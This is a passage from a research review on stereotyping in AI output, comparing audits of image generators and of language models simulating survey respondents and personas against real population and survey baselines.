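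All three models drew too few Black people. Imagen produced only 172 Black faces in 15,000 pictures, and it fell short of the census for every prompt where their real share was above 5%. The shortfall was largest for surnames and places where more than 40% of people are Black. A model that draws almost no Black people anywhere understates the real difference between Baltimore and the rest of the country. Stable Diffusion also understated a difference between jobs, drawing too many Asian chief executives and actors and too few Asian nail technicians.

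Some results were close to the census. For the surnames Schmidt, Chen and Kim, changing fewer than one in ten of each model's pictures would have made them match. All three models also came fairly close for software developers, the job for which Bianchi and colleagues reported their most striking figure. The two audits used different labels and models, so comparing them doesn't show how much generators have improved, but clearly not all generators still produce the extreme result from 2022.

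The same pictures also seem to vary too little within groups. Mucher and colleagues used face-recognition software to measure how similar the faces in each racial group were, and in all three models the Black faces were the most similar to one another. The software may account for some of this. Balestri cites a U.S. government evaluation in which false-match rates differed greatly between demographic groups, so a program may rate two faces as similar partly because it is poor at telling faces from that group apart.

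### Asking for the opposite of the stereotype

A user who dislikes a model's default can name the trait they want in the prompt, but the model may ignore it. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with sets of three prompts for the same scene, such as a person, a Black person and a White person sprinting on a track. The scenes come from two collections of stereotypes that people wrote down for earlier research, so the baseline is what people believe, not population figures.

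The generator Qwen-Image showed the stereotype in 52% of its pictures for neutral prompts and the opposite in 5%. The 52% figure overstates how often it stereotypes in general, because Dai and colleagues kept only the 1,831 of 4,705 scenes where the neutral picture leaned towards the stereotype. By one automated judge's ratings, only about a third of the 4,705 leaned that way. By a separate measure of similarity between images, the full set had almost no average lean in either direction. Many stereotypes that people can describe evidently do not appear in the pictures.

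Where a default exists, it is hard to override. Dai and colleagues generated three pictures for each prompt. In scenes where all three pictures from the neutral prompt showed the stereotype, Qwen-Image followed 97% of requests for the stereotype but only 54% of requests for the opposite. When asked for the opposite, it still produced the stereotype in 31% of pictures. For example, it drew a man every time the prompt was "a woman mover helping with relocation". In scenes where no neutral picture showed the stereotype, it followed both kinds of request about 38% of the time, so the imbalance isn't just because opposites are harder to draw. Stable Diffusion 3 showed the same pattern.

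### Men and women in the same job

Even when an image generator draws a woman as requested, it may depict her differently from a man. To isolate this effect, Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Strike a POSE Auditing and Undoing Gender Depiction Bias in Text-to-Image Generation*, requested a man and a woman in the same job and had the generator build both pictures from the same random noise, so that only the gender word differed. They did this 50 times for each of 20 occupations in four generators with public weights.

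To avoid deciding in advance what to look for, the study used a vision model to describe each picture without mentioning gender, and built a list of features from the descriptions before comparing men with women. In all four generators, men were more often doing the job and looking down at their work, while women were more often idle, posing or smiling. Men were also more often shown with tools of the trade, such as the firefighter's hose or the judge's gavel, and with watches and glasses that weren't in any prompt. Women looked younger than men in 79 of the 80 combinations of job and generator, and the average age gap ranged from 1.8 to 9.1 years across generators.

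Gender alone doesn't explain the difference in posture, which appeared only when Chakraborty and colleagues named an occupation in the prompt. Without one, both the men and the women posed. The difference tended to be larger in jobs where women are rarer, significantly so in three of the four generators. The age difference between men and women also grew with the job's pay in three of the four.

This resembles the exaggeration of distinctive traits, but the audit has no real-world baseline. It didn't measure how often real female electricians pose for photographs, or how old they are compared with male electricians. Chakraborty and colleagues show that the generators depict men and women in the same job differently, but not whether they do so more than photographers do.

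### Traditional dress and other national markers

Traditional dress comes closer to testing the representativeness theory because it can be rare in a country yet still much more common there than elsewhere. In an invented example, 5% of people at ordinary meals in one country wear it, compared with 0.1% elsewhere. Sharpening with a power of 2 would cut the 5% to about 0.3%, while representativeness weighting with θ at 1 would raise it to about 73%.

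Audits find an excess of cultural markers in generated images. *Culture in Action* (2025) uses a metric to extract the most exaggerated features from generated scenes of social activities. For people eating in Indonesia, these are batik clothing, "ubiquitous sarongs" and large bamboo decorations. For people eating in India, they include oversized festival lamps and embellished saris. For celebrations in China, they are pagoda-style roofs, silk robes and red lanterns.

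The pictures of meals are better evidence than the pictures of celebrations. Red lanterns may be common at real Chinese celebrations, in which case sharpening could also make them more common in the pictures. The list of features for Iran includes giant domes, which are an unlikely backdrop to most Iranian meals. However, the list doesn't show how common each feature is. A proper test would need the share of Indonesians who wear batik at dinner, the share of people elsewhere who do, and the share in the pictures.

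Everyday activities would be well suited to testing generated images against real populations. *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (2025) uses 480 prompts that combine 16 countries, ten activities (including hiking, grocery shopping and being at home) and three subjects (a person, a man and a woman). It has two pictures for each prompt, so the same activity can be compared across countries. It also includes pictures from an Indian generator, Kalaido.ai, that show Indian men and women doing everyday activities without exotic dress or settings, which suggests that image generators don't inevitably exoticize them.

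People from the places depicted notice other errors. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), eight groups judged pictures of their own cultures, and repeatedly complained about the clothing. The only Swiss German in one group marked down pictures of Swiss people in Bavarian lederhosen, while the French-speaking Swiss participants didn't object. If hardly any Swiss people dress like Bavarians, the pictures show a neighbour's distinctive trait, an error that changing the proportions of real Swiss clothing wouldn't produce. Pictures of Kampala, Uganda's capital, showed only rural scenes and poor people. Earlier, Bianchi and colleagues had found that Stable Diffusion drew a simple hut even when they asked for "an African man and his mansion".

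Even an accurate count of how often people wear batik at dinner would not rule out sharpening as the explanation. Traditional dress may be rare in a country but common in online photographs that name the country, since people have more reason to photograph a festival than an ordinary lunch. If 60% of those photographs showed traditional dress, sharpening would raise the share to 69% without any comparison between countries. The generated pictures would then overrepresent a trait that is rare in real life but already common in the training data. Checking whether this happened requires the training images.

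### Corrections that overshoot

Developers adjust their generators to counter such patterns, but some corrections create new errors. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings (Gizmodo, 2024). After complaints, described in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024), Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) acknowledged that some of the pictures were "inaccurate or even offensive".

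Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* also quotes an explanation from Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google. He wrote that the company, in trying to make Gemini show varied people, had overlooked requests where such variety was clearly wrong. Showing varied faces might bring pictures of software developers closer to the actual workforce, but doing the same for German soldiers of the 1940s is an extreme case of flattening because it removes a real difference between groups.

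Corrections for bias can also be too narrow. Bianchi and colleagues found that OpenAI's DALL-E, which had safeguards against bias, drew workers with a range of skin tones. But it still gave an African man a more worn-down house than an American man, and when they asked for a disabled woman leading a meeting, it drew her listening to someone else. They suggest that the developers had addressed occupational bias because researchers had studied it most.

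It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a model's output reflects the model itself or a correction added by the company. Balestri suggests that Gemini's output of 94% women may be an overcorrection of an earlier male bias, and Contreras thinks that hidden prompt rewriting or image filtering most likely explains Nova Canvas's balance. Neither had evidence from inside the companies. An audit of a closed model like these can compare its output with real populations, but it can't show whether the model departed from its training data. A generator that matches the workforce exactly could have learned from balanced pictures, or it could have exaggerated a bias in its data that a later correction cancelled. Seshadri and colleagues could separate the model's contribution from that of its data because they could examine the pictures used to train Stable Diffusion.

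## How language models answer for groups

Surveys record what members of a group say about themselves, which gives researchers a firm baseline for testing language models. Researchers can ask a model to estimate where a group stands, as a voter might guess where the Republican Party stands on abortion, or to answer as though it were one member of the group. Most models exaggerate the differences between groups when they estimate. When models answer as members, some studies report differences several times their real size, while others report differences a fifth of their real size.

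### Placing the parties on a scale

Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025) applied the representativeness theory to language models in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*. They took ten questions from the American National Election Survey, which Bordalo and colleagues had also used to compare people's own positions with their guesses about the two parties. Nine have a scale from 1 (most liberal) to 7 (most conservative), and the tenth, on abortion, has four positions. Jeoung and colleagues asked six models where each party stands and repeated every question 20 times.

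On a health insurance question with answers from 1 (a government plan) to 7 (private insurance), Republicans placed themselves at 4.9 on average and Democrats at 3.1. People guessed that the averages were 5.1 and 2.9. GPT-3.5 answered 6.9 and 2.3, a gap of 4.6 points instead of the actual 1.8. Across the nine seven-point questions, the average gap between Republicans and Democrats was 1.1 points in their own answers, 1.5 in people's guesses, just over 2 in Llama 2's answers, and 3.7 in GPT-3.5's.

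To sum up each model in one number, the researchers used the linear form of the theory:

guess for Republicans = Republicans' own average + γ × (Republicans' own average − Democrats' own average)

The guess is right when γ is 0 and overshoots by as much as the real gap between the parties when γ is 1. If both groups' answers follow bell curves with the same spread, γ equals θ, the exponent in representativeness weighting.

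| | γ, election survey | Standard deviation | γ, moral questionnaire | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's guesses | 0.44 | 1.16 | – | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.59 | 2.19 | −0.33 | 2.18 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.76 | 1.75 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.86 | 1.74 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 1.13 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.66 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Gemini Pro | 1.66 | 1.03 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

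On the election questions, every model had a higher average γ than people did, but the large standard deviations show that γ varied widely from one question to the next. With only ten questions, the averages for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini were more than two standard errors above zero, but those for the other three models were not. The moral questionnaire, which 450 Democrats and 266 Republicans answered, gave weaker results. Llama 2 barely exaggerated on it, and Llama 3 placed Republicans too close to Democrats. The exaggeration on this questionnaire was mostly about loyalty and authority.

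Llama 2's γ ranges from −1.14 on the rights of people accused of crimes to 4.18 on women's rights, whereas it would be about the same on every question if θ were a fixed property of the model. Part of this variation arises because Republicans and Democrats differ by only 0.27 points on women's rights, so even a modest overshoot is several times the real gap. Removing that question also lowers the human figure from 0.44 to 0.13. Taking the median across questions avoids this problem, and γ is still higher for the models than for people. The median is 0.12 for people and between 0.56 and 1.48 for the four models with published results for each question.

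The coefficient also covers only Republicans. On women's rights, people placed Republicans 0.9 points too far towards the conservative end, but they also placed Democrats 0.4 points too far in the same direction. Some of their error was therefore a shift common to both parties, which didn't widen the gap between them. In a separate check, GPT-4 placed Democrats about 1.4 points too far to the left and Republicans about half a point too far to the right, so the coefficient leaves out the larger of its two errors. Those errors hardly changed as the temperature, which controls randomness, rose from 0 to 2, so that setting doesn't explain them.

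A more serious doubt is that the baseline and the model's answers may describe different years. The survey has run since 1948, and its respondents guessed about the parties of their own day, but the prompt gives the model no year. If the parties have moved apart, a model that describes today's parties correctly will seem to exaggerate when its answers are compared with data pooled over decades. The missing year might therefore explain why models overshoot by more than people do. The mismatch between parties and their ordinary supporters can't easily explain this, because it affects the human guesses too.

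### Whether representativeness explains the overshoot

A model can exaggerate the gap between parties by sharpening, which means favouring each party's most common answer, without giving extra weight to distinctive positions. Two of the ten questions help to distinguish these two effects. On defence spending, the most common Republican answer is 4, but the most representative is 6, which is 2.36 times as common among Republicans as among Democrats. Sharpening would pull the party's average of 4.7 towards 4, but the four models with detailed results placed the party higher, between 5.0 and 6.7. On the general scale from liberal to conservative, 6 is both the most common and the most representative Republican answer, and the largest overshoot was 0.9 points, compared with 2.0 on defence.

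Bordalo and colleagues found the same pattern in people, and it favours representativeness over sharpening as an explanation. But two questions are weak evidence, and a model that had learned what Republican politicians say about defence would also answer 6, even without any weighting.

Jeoung and colleagues offer two further measures, but neither adds much. The first, ε, is the same overshoot divided by a figure for how representative the group's two most distinctive positions are. That figure is never negative, so ε is positive whenever a model overshoots, whatever the reason. The published values also look unreliable. Llama 3's ε for Republicans has the same published value and standard deviation as its γ, and Qwen's ε differs from its γ by only 0.01. GPT-4's average ε for Republicans is −0.08, although all ten of its values for single questions are positive.

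The other measure, κ, uses the position that best distinguishes the parties in the model's own answers. It divides that position's share of the Republican answers by its share of the Democratic answers, then divides the result by the share of real Republicans who hold the position. The researchers add one to every count to avoid dividing by zero. If a model places Republicans at 5 in all 20 runs and Democrats at 4 in all 20, the ratio between the two shares is 21 to 1. It would be the same if the model placed them at 7 and 1. A high κ therefore shows that a model repeats its answers, but it is a poor measure of how far apart the model places the parties.

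The evidence that warnings help comes from κ. Jeoung and colleagues tried three remedies: explaining the representativeness heuristic before the question, asking the model to revise its answer after such an explanation, and asking for reasons. GPT-4's κ on the election questions fell from 115 to between 25 and 33. But when Llama 2 and GPT-4 were asked for reasons, κ fell by a factor of exactly 3.5 in 11 of 20 cases. Unchanged, unanimous answers would produce the same drop if the plain question was run 20 times and the new one five times, because 21 divided by 6 is 3.5. Much of the apparent benefit may therefore come from a different number of runs. The remedies did little to lower κ in the other two open models. Qwen's went from 11.0 to about 10, and Llama 3's rose from 10.8 to 16.9 after the explanation.

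The experiment also does not test the theory's most distinctive prediction, that a stereotype changes with the reference group, because each prompt names one party and no comparison. A further test could ask a model to place Republicans relative to Democrats, and then relative to a party further to the right, to see whether the placement changes.

### Answering as one person

Companies and researchers now also use models as substitutes for survey respondents. They write a persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as a person with stated characteristics, and treat the replies as answers from a sample of people. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested this practice on two large surveys. The General Social Survey provided answers from 14,704 Americans to ten questions on subjects such as trust, abortion and banks. The World Values Survey provided answers from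 91,774 people in 63 countries to 16 questions about values.

The team tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each question, they took about 100 real respondents and gave the model each one's profile. The American profiles listed age, sex, race, education, region, political views and party. The international ones listed age, sex, education, country and whether the person lived in a town or the countryside. In one prompt, the team asked the model to predict the person's answer, and in another they asked for the probability of every possible answer.

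Chen and colleagues then measured how strongly the answers depend on group membership. They divided the variation between group averages by the total variation among individuals, a ratio called eta-squared. It is 0 when knowing a person's group doesn't help predict their answer and 1 when the group fully determines it.

Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. On whether it is better for men to work and women to look after the home, the figures are about 10% for people and 60% to 69% for the models. These are the extreme cases. The median increase for the American survey was 3 to 10 percentage points, depending on the model and the prompt. That median covers only three of the ten questions, because the answers to the others have no natural numerical order. A second measure, which doesn't need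 ordered answers, also showed stronger links between group and answer in both Claude models.

Group membership can explain a larger share of the variation in answers even if the groups' averages haven't moved apart, because answers within each group may vary less. Suppose two groups of equal size have average answers of 2.9 and 3.1, and the standard deviation within each is 1. Each average lies 0.1 from the overall average, so the variance between groups is 0.1 squared, or 0.01. The variance within groups is 1, so group membership explains about 1% of the total. If the standard deviation within each group falls to 0.1 and the averages stay the same, the variance within groups also becomes 0.01, and group membership explains 50%.

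| Group averages | Standard deviation within each group | Gap | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 and 3.1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1% |
| 2.9 and 3.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 50% |

A rise from 1.5% to 67% could therefore reflect exaggerated gaps, too little within-group spread, or both. The prompt encourages the loss of spread. A model that must predict one person's answer from a short profile does best by always naming the most likely answer for that profile, so everyone with the same profile gives the same answer.

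Always giving a group's most common answer can also change the gap between groups. If 55% of liberals and 45% of conservatives agree with a statement, the best guess is "agree" for every liberal and "disagree" for every conservative. A model that guesses this way is right 55% of the time, compared with 50.5% for one that draws answers in the true proportions, but it turns a gap of 10 points into one of 100. If 80% of liberals and 60% of conservatives agree, the best guess is "agree" for everyone, and the gap of 20 points disappears. This is the extreme form of sharpening. It exaggerates the gap when the groups have different majority answers and removes it when they have the same one, without comparing the groups.

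Asking for probabilities should avoid the problem, and it did bring the overall distribution of answers much closer to the real one. But its effect on the explained share was mixed, so single answers can't be the whole explanation for the increase. The median increase fell from 14 points to 5 for Llama 70B on the World Values Survey but rose from 8 to 10 for Sonnet on the American survey.

### Gaps between segments

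Chen and colleagues also measured the gaps between groups directly. For every question and characteristic, they calculated the share of each group that answered at the high end of the scale, then subtracted the lowest share from the highest. When Sonnet gave single answers, its median gap was 2.3 times the real one in the American survey and 2.5 times in the international one. Across all four models, the medians ranged from 1.3 to 4.1 times the real gap in the American survey and from 2.0 to 4.7 times in the international one.

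The models sometimes produce large gaps between groups that barely differ in reality. Real respondents with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points on whether the government or individuals should provide for people's needs, while simulated respondents differed by 74. In the international survey, up to 41% of comparisons had a real gap of no more than 10 points and a simulated gap of at least 25.

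The small samples inflate these figures. The human shares come from the full surveys, but the models' shares come from about 100 profiles per question. If 100 people were split evenly into seven political categories, with about 14 in each, and political views had no effect on an answer that 18% of people give, the highest and lowest shares would still differ by about 28 points on average by chance. Real confidence in banks varies by 11 points across those categories, so chance alone could more than double the gap. Small samples also inflate the explained share. Seven categories unrelated to the answer would explain about 6% of the variation among 100 people, as much as many of the median increases. Chen and colleagues ran every prompt twice, but this hardly enlarges the sample, since only 1% to 3% of the Claude models' American answers changed between runs.

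Chance would not produce the most dramatic results, such as an explained share of 67% or a 74-point gap between a few levels of education. The evidence for exaggeration is therefore strong on particular questions, but the typical size of the effect is uncertain.

The models also often gave the wrong group the highest score. Sonnet's highest-scoring group differed from the real one in 50% of American comparisons and 72% of international ones. The emphasis on identity did not make the answers more accurate either. A simple table of the most common answers among real people with similar characteristics was right 59% of the time in the American survey, which the best model only matched. On the international questions, the table was right 39% of the time, while the models' single answers were right between 17% and 25% of the time.

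### When differences shrink

*Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026) had a similar purpose but found the reverse. (This is a different Wang from the one who asked GPT-4 to answer as a person with impaired vision.) The study tested eleven open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on two American surveys. It used 1,000 respondents and 63 questions from a Pew Research Center survey on economic inequality, and 1,513 respondents and 27 questions from a survey on national identity. For each respondent, the models received eight of the person's answers to other questions and a profile with 15 entries, such as age, race, income and religion. The profile did not include the person's party or political views.

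Wang and colleagues computed the probability that a model gave to each possible answer, instead of asking for a single reply, and averaged those probabilities over each group. For real differences of at least 5 points that were too large to be chance, about 1,270 in each survey, they divided the model's difference by the real one. A ratio of 1 is correct, a ratio between 0 and 1 means the model flattens the difference, and a negative ratio means it reverses the difference.

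For the median model, the ratio was 0.21 in both surveys. The models' medians ranged from 0.01 to 0.85, so all of them shrank the typical difference. Predictions from incomplete information normally shrink differences somewhat. To allow for this, the team fitted a standard statistical model to other people's answers and gave it the same profiles and earlier answers. It recovered 0.74 of the typical difference in the inequality survey and 0.55 in the other, far more than the median language model did with much the same information about each person.

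The language models reproduced group differences in people's circumstances more often than differences in their attitudes. Wang and colleagues divided the inequality survey into questions about circumstances, such as debts and savings, and questions about attitudes, such as what the government should do. They counted a difference as reproduced if the model also showed one of at least 5 points, in the right direction and too large to be chance. The median model reproduced 76% of the differences in circumstances but only 22% of those in attitudes, while the statistical model reproduced 92% and 77%. The researchers made this split while exploring the data, so it needs a fresh test, but the contrast is large and also appears among real differences of 20 points or more.

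The clearest example is religion, where the median model kept 63% of the typical difference between groups in circumstances but none of it in attitudes. Models also sometimes got the direction wrong. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government has no responsibility for retirement income, but seven of the eleven models showed atheists as more likely to say so. In the national identity survey, differences by ethnic origin almost disappeared (median ratio 0.01), while differences by household income were much better preserved (0.71).

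The results for race lie in between. White respondents were 20 percentage points more likely than Black respondents to think the government should not make reducing economic inequality a priority. Seven of the eleven models placed the two groups within 5 points of each other, even though the profile stated the person's race. Across all the attitude questions, the models together reproduced 46% of the differences by race and 18% of those by religion.

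### The profile and the person behind it

A model could produce a group difference because it uses each person's earlier answers, or because it reacts to a word in the profile. To find out which, Wang and colleagues shuffled the profiles. Each simulated respondent kept their own eight earlier answers but received someone else's age, race, income and so on. The researchers then sorted the results once by the profile in the prompt and once by the person's real characteristics.

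People with incomes of at least $100,000 were 45 points more likely than those earning $30,000 to $50,000 to own stocks or similar investments outside a retirement account. The median model showed a 51-point difference when the researchers sorted the shuffled results by the income in the prompt, but only a 2-point difference when they sorted them by the person's real income. Across all questions in the inequality survey, sorting by the group in the prompt reproduced 36% of the real differences, while sorting by the person's real group reproduced 12%.

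So the models base their answers mainly on the group label, which helps explain why the same method can exaggerate one difference and lose another. Income predicts share ownership well, so a model that relies on the label gets that difference about right or slightly too large. Religion predicts views on pensions less well, and there the person's own answers would have helped. The statistical model, which drew more on those answers, reproduced 27% of the differences when the team sorted its shuffled results by person.

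More information about each person may not solve the problem. Toubia (2025) reports that digital twins, which simulate particular people, capture some relative differences among individuals but not each person's unique judgments. Wang and colleagues cite related work in which twins built from hundreds of a person's answers responded much like twins given only demographic facts.

The label can also have almost no effect. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, tested Mistral-7B, a small open model, on 169 groups that combine two characteristics, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29. Robbani replaced the whole identity in the prompt and measured how much closer the model's predicted answers came to those of the new group. They came about 0.004 closer, roughly 1% of the model's average error of 0.37. In a version trained to follow instructions, the improvement was 3.9% of the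 error. In one example, younger and older adults differed by 11 points, but the model's predictions changed by only 1.7 points.

The example shows flattening, but the average is harder to interpret, because a low score can come from a model that ignores identity or from one that overreacts to it. Robbani's measure counts only movement towards the new group's real answers. If the real figure for the new group is 50% and the model's answer moves from 40% to 60%, its error is 10 points both before and after, so the measure records no improvement despite the large change.

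For every pair of groups, Robbani also compared the distance between their real survey answers with the distance between the model's internal states as it processed descriptions of the two groups. In one attention head, a small part of the network, the correlation between these distances reached about 0.6 for groups defined by age and party or by education and income. For groups defined by race and religion, the correlation was only 0.2 to 0.3 in even the best head. The model's internal states thus reflect fairly well how some American groups differ, but this information has little effect on its answers. When Robbani copied internal states from one group's prompt into another's, the answers changed clearly only for groups defined by race and political ideology.

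The map was too coarse to replace a survey. A simple formula based on one attention head gave estimates 21% to 31% closer to the real answers than the model's own replies, but it could hardly rank the groups on any single question. It worked better still to ignore the group and predict its answer from the average of other real groups' answers to the same question.

### Which differences grow and which shrink

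The studies differ in what they put in the prompt, how they collect answers and what they count as a gap, and each choice shifts the result in a predictable direction.

| | Politics in the prompt | Form of the answer | Measure of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeoung and colleagues | Yes, the party is the group | A position on a scale | Overshoot for Republicans |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes, in the American survey | One answer, or a probability for each | Highest group minus lowest, in any direction |
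| Wang and colleagues | No | Probability of each answer | Model's difference divided by a real difference of at least 5 points |
| Robbani | In four of six types of group | Probability of each answer | Movement towards the group's real answers |

Whether a model appears to flatten or exaggerate group differences can depend on whether the measure accounts for their direction. Suppose Catholics actually score 10 points higher than atheists on some question, but a model puts atheists 20 points ahead. Chen and colleagues' measure would treat this as a doubled gap, while Wang and colleagues' would give a ratio of −2, which lowers the model's median and counts as a reversal. Since Sonnet picked the wrong top group in at least half of the comparisons, some of its inflated gaps must be reversals. These errors do not fit the representativeness theory well, because a stereotype with a kernel of truth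 should at least have the groups in the right order.

The choice of questions also affects the results. Wang and colleagues examine only real differences, so their test can't detect ones that a model invents. The most striking cases of exaggeration, on banks, women's rights and government support, all involve groups that barely differ. A model can invent such differences and still understate most of the larger ones, so both studies could be right about the questions they cover.

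The form of the answer may explain another conflict. The Pew Research Center built digital twins of its own survey respondents from their profiles and earlier answers, much the same material that Wang and colleagues used. Yet Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that the simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look nearly universal. Errors were especially common for Republicans and Black adults, according to Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*

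Pew collected one answer from each twin, and Wang and colleagues suggest that this can turn a common opinion into a near-unanimous one. But if a model draws its answers at random from its own probabilities, the group averages stay the same in a large sample. The gap between groups grows only if the model gives its most likely answer more often than those probabilities imply. Chen and colleagues tested both kinds of prompt, but their results are inconclusive because asking for probabilities lowered the explained share in some cases and raised it in others.

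Models exaggerate political differences more reliably than differences in any other characteristic. The overshoot in party placements and the two largest increases in explained variation involve party or ideology. The study that found the most consistent flattening left both out of its profiles. However, naming a person's politics does not always have this effect. In Mistral-7B, changing a person's age group and party improved the match with the new group by 0.017, and changing religion and party improved it by 0.002. Both improvements are very small compared with the model's error of 0.37.

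A model's accuracy may also depend on how well known the question is. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, a report from the survey company Verasight, Morris, Leff and Enns found that a model's estimates came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. These are errors in overall results, not in group differences, but they suggest that a model's success on a well-known partisan question is a poor guide to how well it will predict differences between the same groups on an obscure one.

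Larger models separate groups more in both sets of results. Wang and colleagues ran five families of models in two sizes each, and the larger model had the higher ratio in every family and both surveys. In the inequality survey, the ratio rose from 0.60 to 0.85 between the two sizes of Gemma 4, and from 0.18 to 0.64 between those of Qwen 3.5. In the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, group membership explained more of the variation for the larger model of each pair, in every comparison where both models gave usable output. This tendency makes larger models more accurate where smaller ones flatten a real difference, but less accurate where the groups hardly differ. Results from a small model such as Mistral-7B are therefore weak evidence of how current large models behave, and a larger model is no safer for a researcher who wants to know whether a difference exists at all.

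## Caricature in written portrayals

Survey answers come on a scale, so researchers can compare group averages, but self-descriptions, forum comments and short stories have no scale, so researchers must decide what to count before they can measure exaggeration. Much of the later work builds on two methods from 2023. One counts the words that distinguish portrayals of different groups, and the other measures how far a text strays from its topic towards the identity of its supposed author.

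### Words that set a group apart

Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023), in *Marked Personas*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to describe imaginary people, using prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." They collected 90 descriptions from each model for every combination of five racial or ethnic groups and three genders, or 2,700 in all.

Cheng and colleagues' method relies on the observation that people name some social categories and leave others unsaid. American writers, for example, often mention that someone is Black but seldom that someone is White. Linguists call the named category marked and the unnamed one unmarked. They therefore used the unmarked groups, White people and men, as the reference groups.

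They then compared word frequencies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "heritage" appears 30 times in 10,000 words about Asian people and 5 times in 10,000 words about White people. The odds of the word are about six times as high in the first set, and the natural logarithm of six is about 1.79. Dividing that by its standard error, about 0.48, gives a z-score of 3.7, and any word with a z-score above 1.96 counts as marked. If "heritage" had appeared three times in the first set and once in the second, the z-score would be about 0.95 and the word would not count. The real calculation also uses the other descriptions to make the estimates for rare words more stable. For a combination such as Asian women, a word must pass the threshold in two comparisons, one with White people and one with men.

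The marked words for Asian women included "petite", "delicate" and "almondshaped", and those for Black women included "strength" and "resilience". In one GPT-4 description, a Black woman calls her hair a crown "passed down to me from generations of strong Black women". A White man in the same collection has pale skin and needs sunscreen. None of the top marked words was negative in tone, so a search for insults would have missed them.

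The ratio used to identify marked words is close to the likelihood ratio in the representativeness theory. A marked word is therefore diagnostic of a group within the model's own output, but it isn't necessarily an exaggeration. For example, the marked words for White people include "blonde" and "freckles", traits that are more common among White people. To find exaggeration, a researcher also needs to compare the model's output with human writing.

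Cheng and colleagues had such a baseline for two groups. In an earlier study, Black and White Americans had described themselves and had also written descriptions imagining they were of the other race. Cheng and colleagues counted how often these texts and the models' texts used words from published lists of Black and White stereotypes. The models used more of these words than people did, but only favourable or neutral ones, such as "tall" and "athletic". The generated descriptions never used other words on the lists, such as "lazy" and "violent".

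GPT-3.5 also used more words from the Black stereotype list for White characters than for Black ones, because it described White men as tall and athletic too. A model can therefore use more stereotype words than people do and still reverse the difference between the groups. The word lists are too crude to show whether the models exaggerated, and Cheng and colleagues did not compare the marked words with human writing.

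### Persona against topic

Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, defined a simulation as caricature if a reader can tell the simulated person from a default speaker and the text emphasises the persona at the expense of the topic. To test both conditions, they collected three sets of 100 texts for each combination of persona and topic. In the first set, a default "person" comments on the topic. In the second, the persona writes with no topic given. In the third, which is the set being tested, the persona comments on the topic.

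For example, a 70-year-old farmer and the default person might both comment on computers. A classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, learns from most of their comments and then sorts the remaining 40. If it gets about 20 right, it has done no better than chance, and the test stops because the farmer's comments can't be told apart from the default person's. If it gets 36 right, it can usually tell them apart, and the test continues.

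The next step is to build an axis with the farmer at one end and computers at the other. The words that distinguish the farmer's topic-free texts from the default person's comments on computers define the two ends, and software measures how closely each text points towards the farmer's end. The score places the farmer's comments on computers between the other two sets:

score = (farmer on computers − person on computers) / (farmer with no topic − person on computers)

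Suppose the average similarities are 0.15 for the farmer on computers, −0.20 for the default person on computers and 0.30 for the farmer with no topic. The score is 0.35 divided by 0.50, or 0.7. A farmer with that score might write at length about harvests and the smell of hay before mentioning the laptop. If the farmer wrote mostly about processors and prices, the similarity might be −0.10 and the score 0.2.

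With GPT-4, the scores were highest for broad, uncontroversial topics such as health or relationships and fell as the topic became more specific. In simulated forum comments, non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas scored highest on average, while men and women scored lowest. For example, a simulated non-binary person's comments on computers and electronics focused on identity.

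The same model produces both ends of this scale, so a score of 0.7 can't show that real farmers mention farming less often, only that the farmer's comments resemble what the model writes for a farmer with no particular topic. A low score doesn't rule out stereotypes either. Simulated women scored low, yet one of them, given no topic, wrote happily about a new vacuum cleaner. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and also that a persona may legitimately affect a text, since some opinions differ greatly between groups.

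### What newer models write

The vocabulary found in 2023 persists in newer models. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) applied the marked-words method to five open models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families, covering the same kinds of groups. The most frequent marked words still included "resilience" for Black personas, "petite" for Asian women and "heritage" for most groups other than White people. The marked words for White men included "beer" and "computer".

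They mainly tested how much the wording of the prompt matters. Some prompts named the group outright ("a Hispanic woman"), some described it in the style of a form ("a person of gender female"), and others only hinted at it through a title and surname ("Ms. Garcia"). The prompts also either told the model directly to take on the role, asked it to think of such a person, or had it continue an interview in which the person had already stated their race and gender. Surnames and the interview format produced the fewest marked words in all five models.

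Prompt wording had its largest effect on the language of the responses. All the prompts were in English, but when Lutz and colleagues asked OLMo-2-32B to think of a person described only by gender and as Hispanic, software classified 98.8% of the self-descriptions as non-English. When the prompt presented the same facts in an interview, the share was zero. Across all models and prompts, the share averaged about 10% for Hispanic personas and under 1% for other groups.

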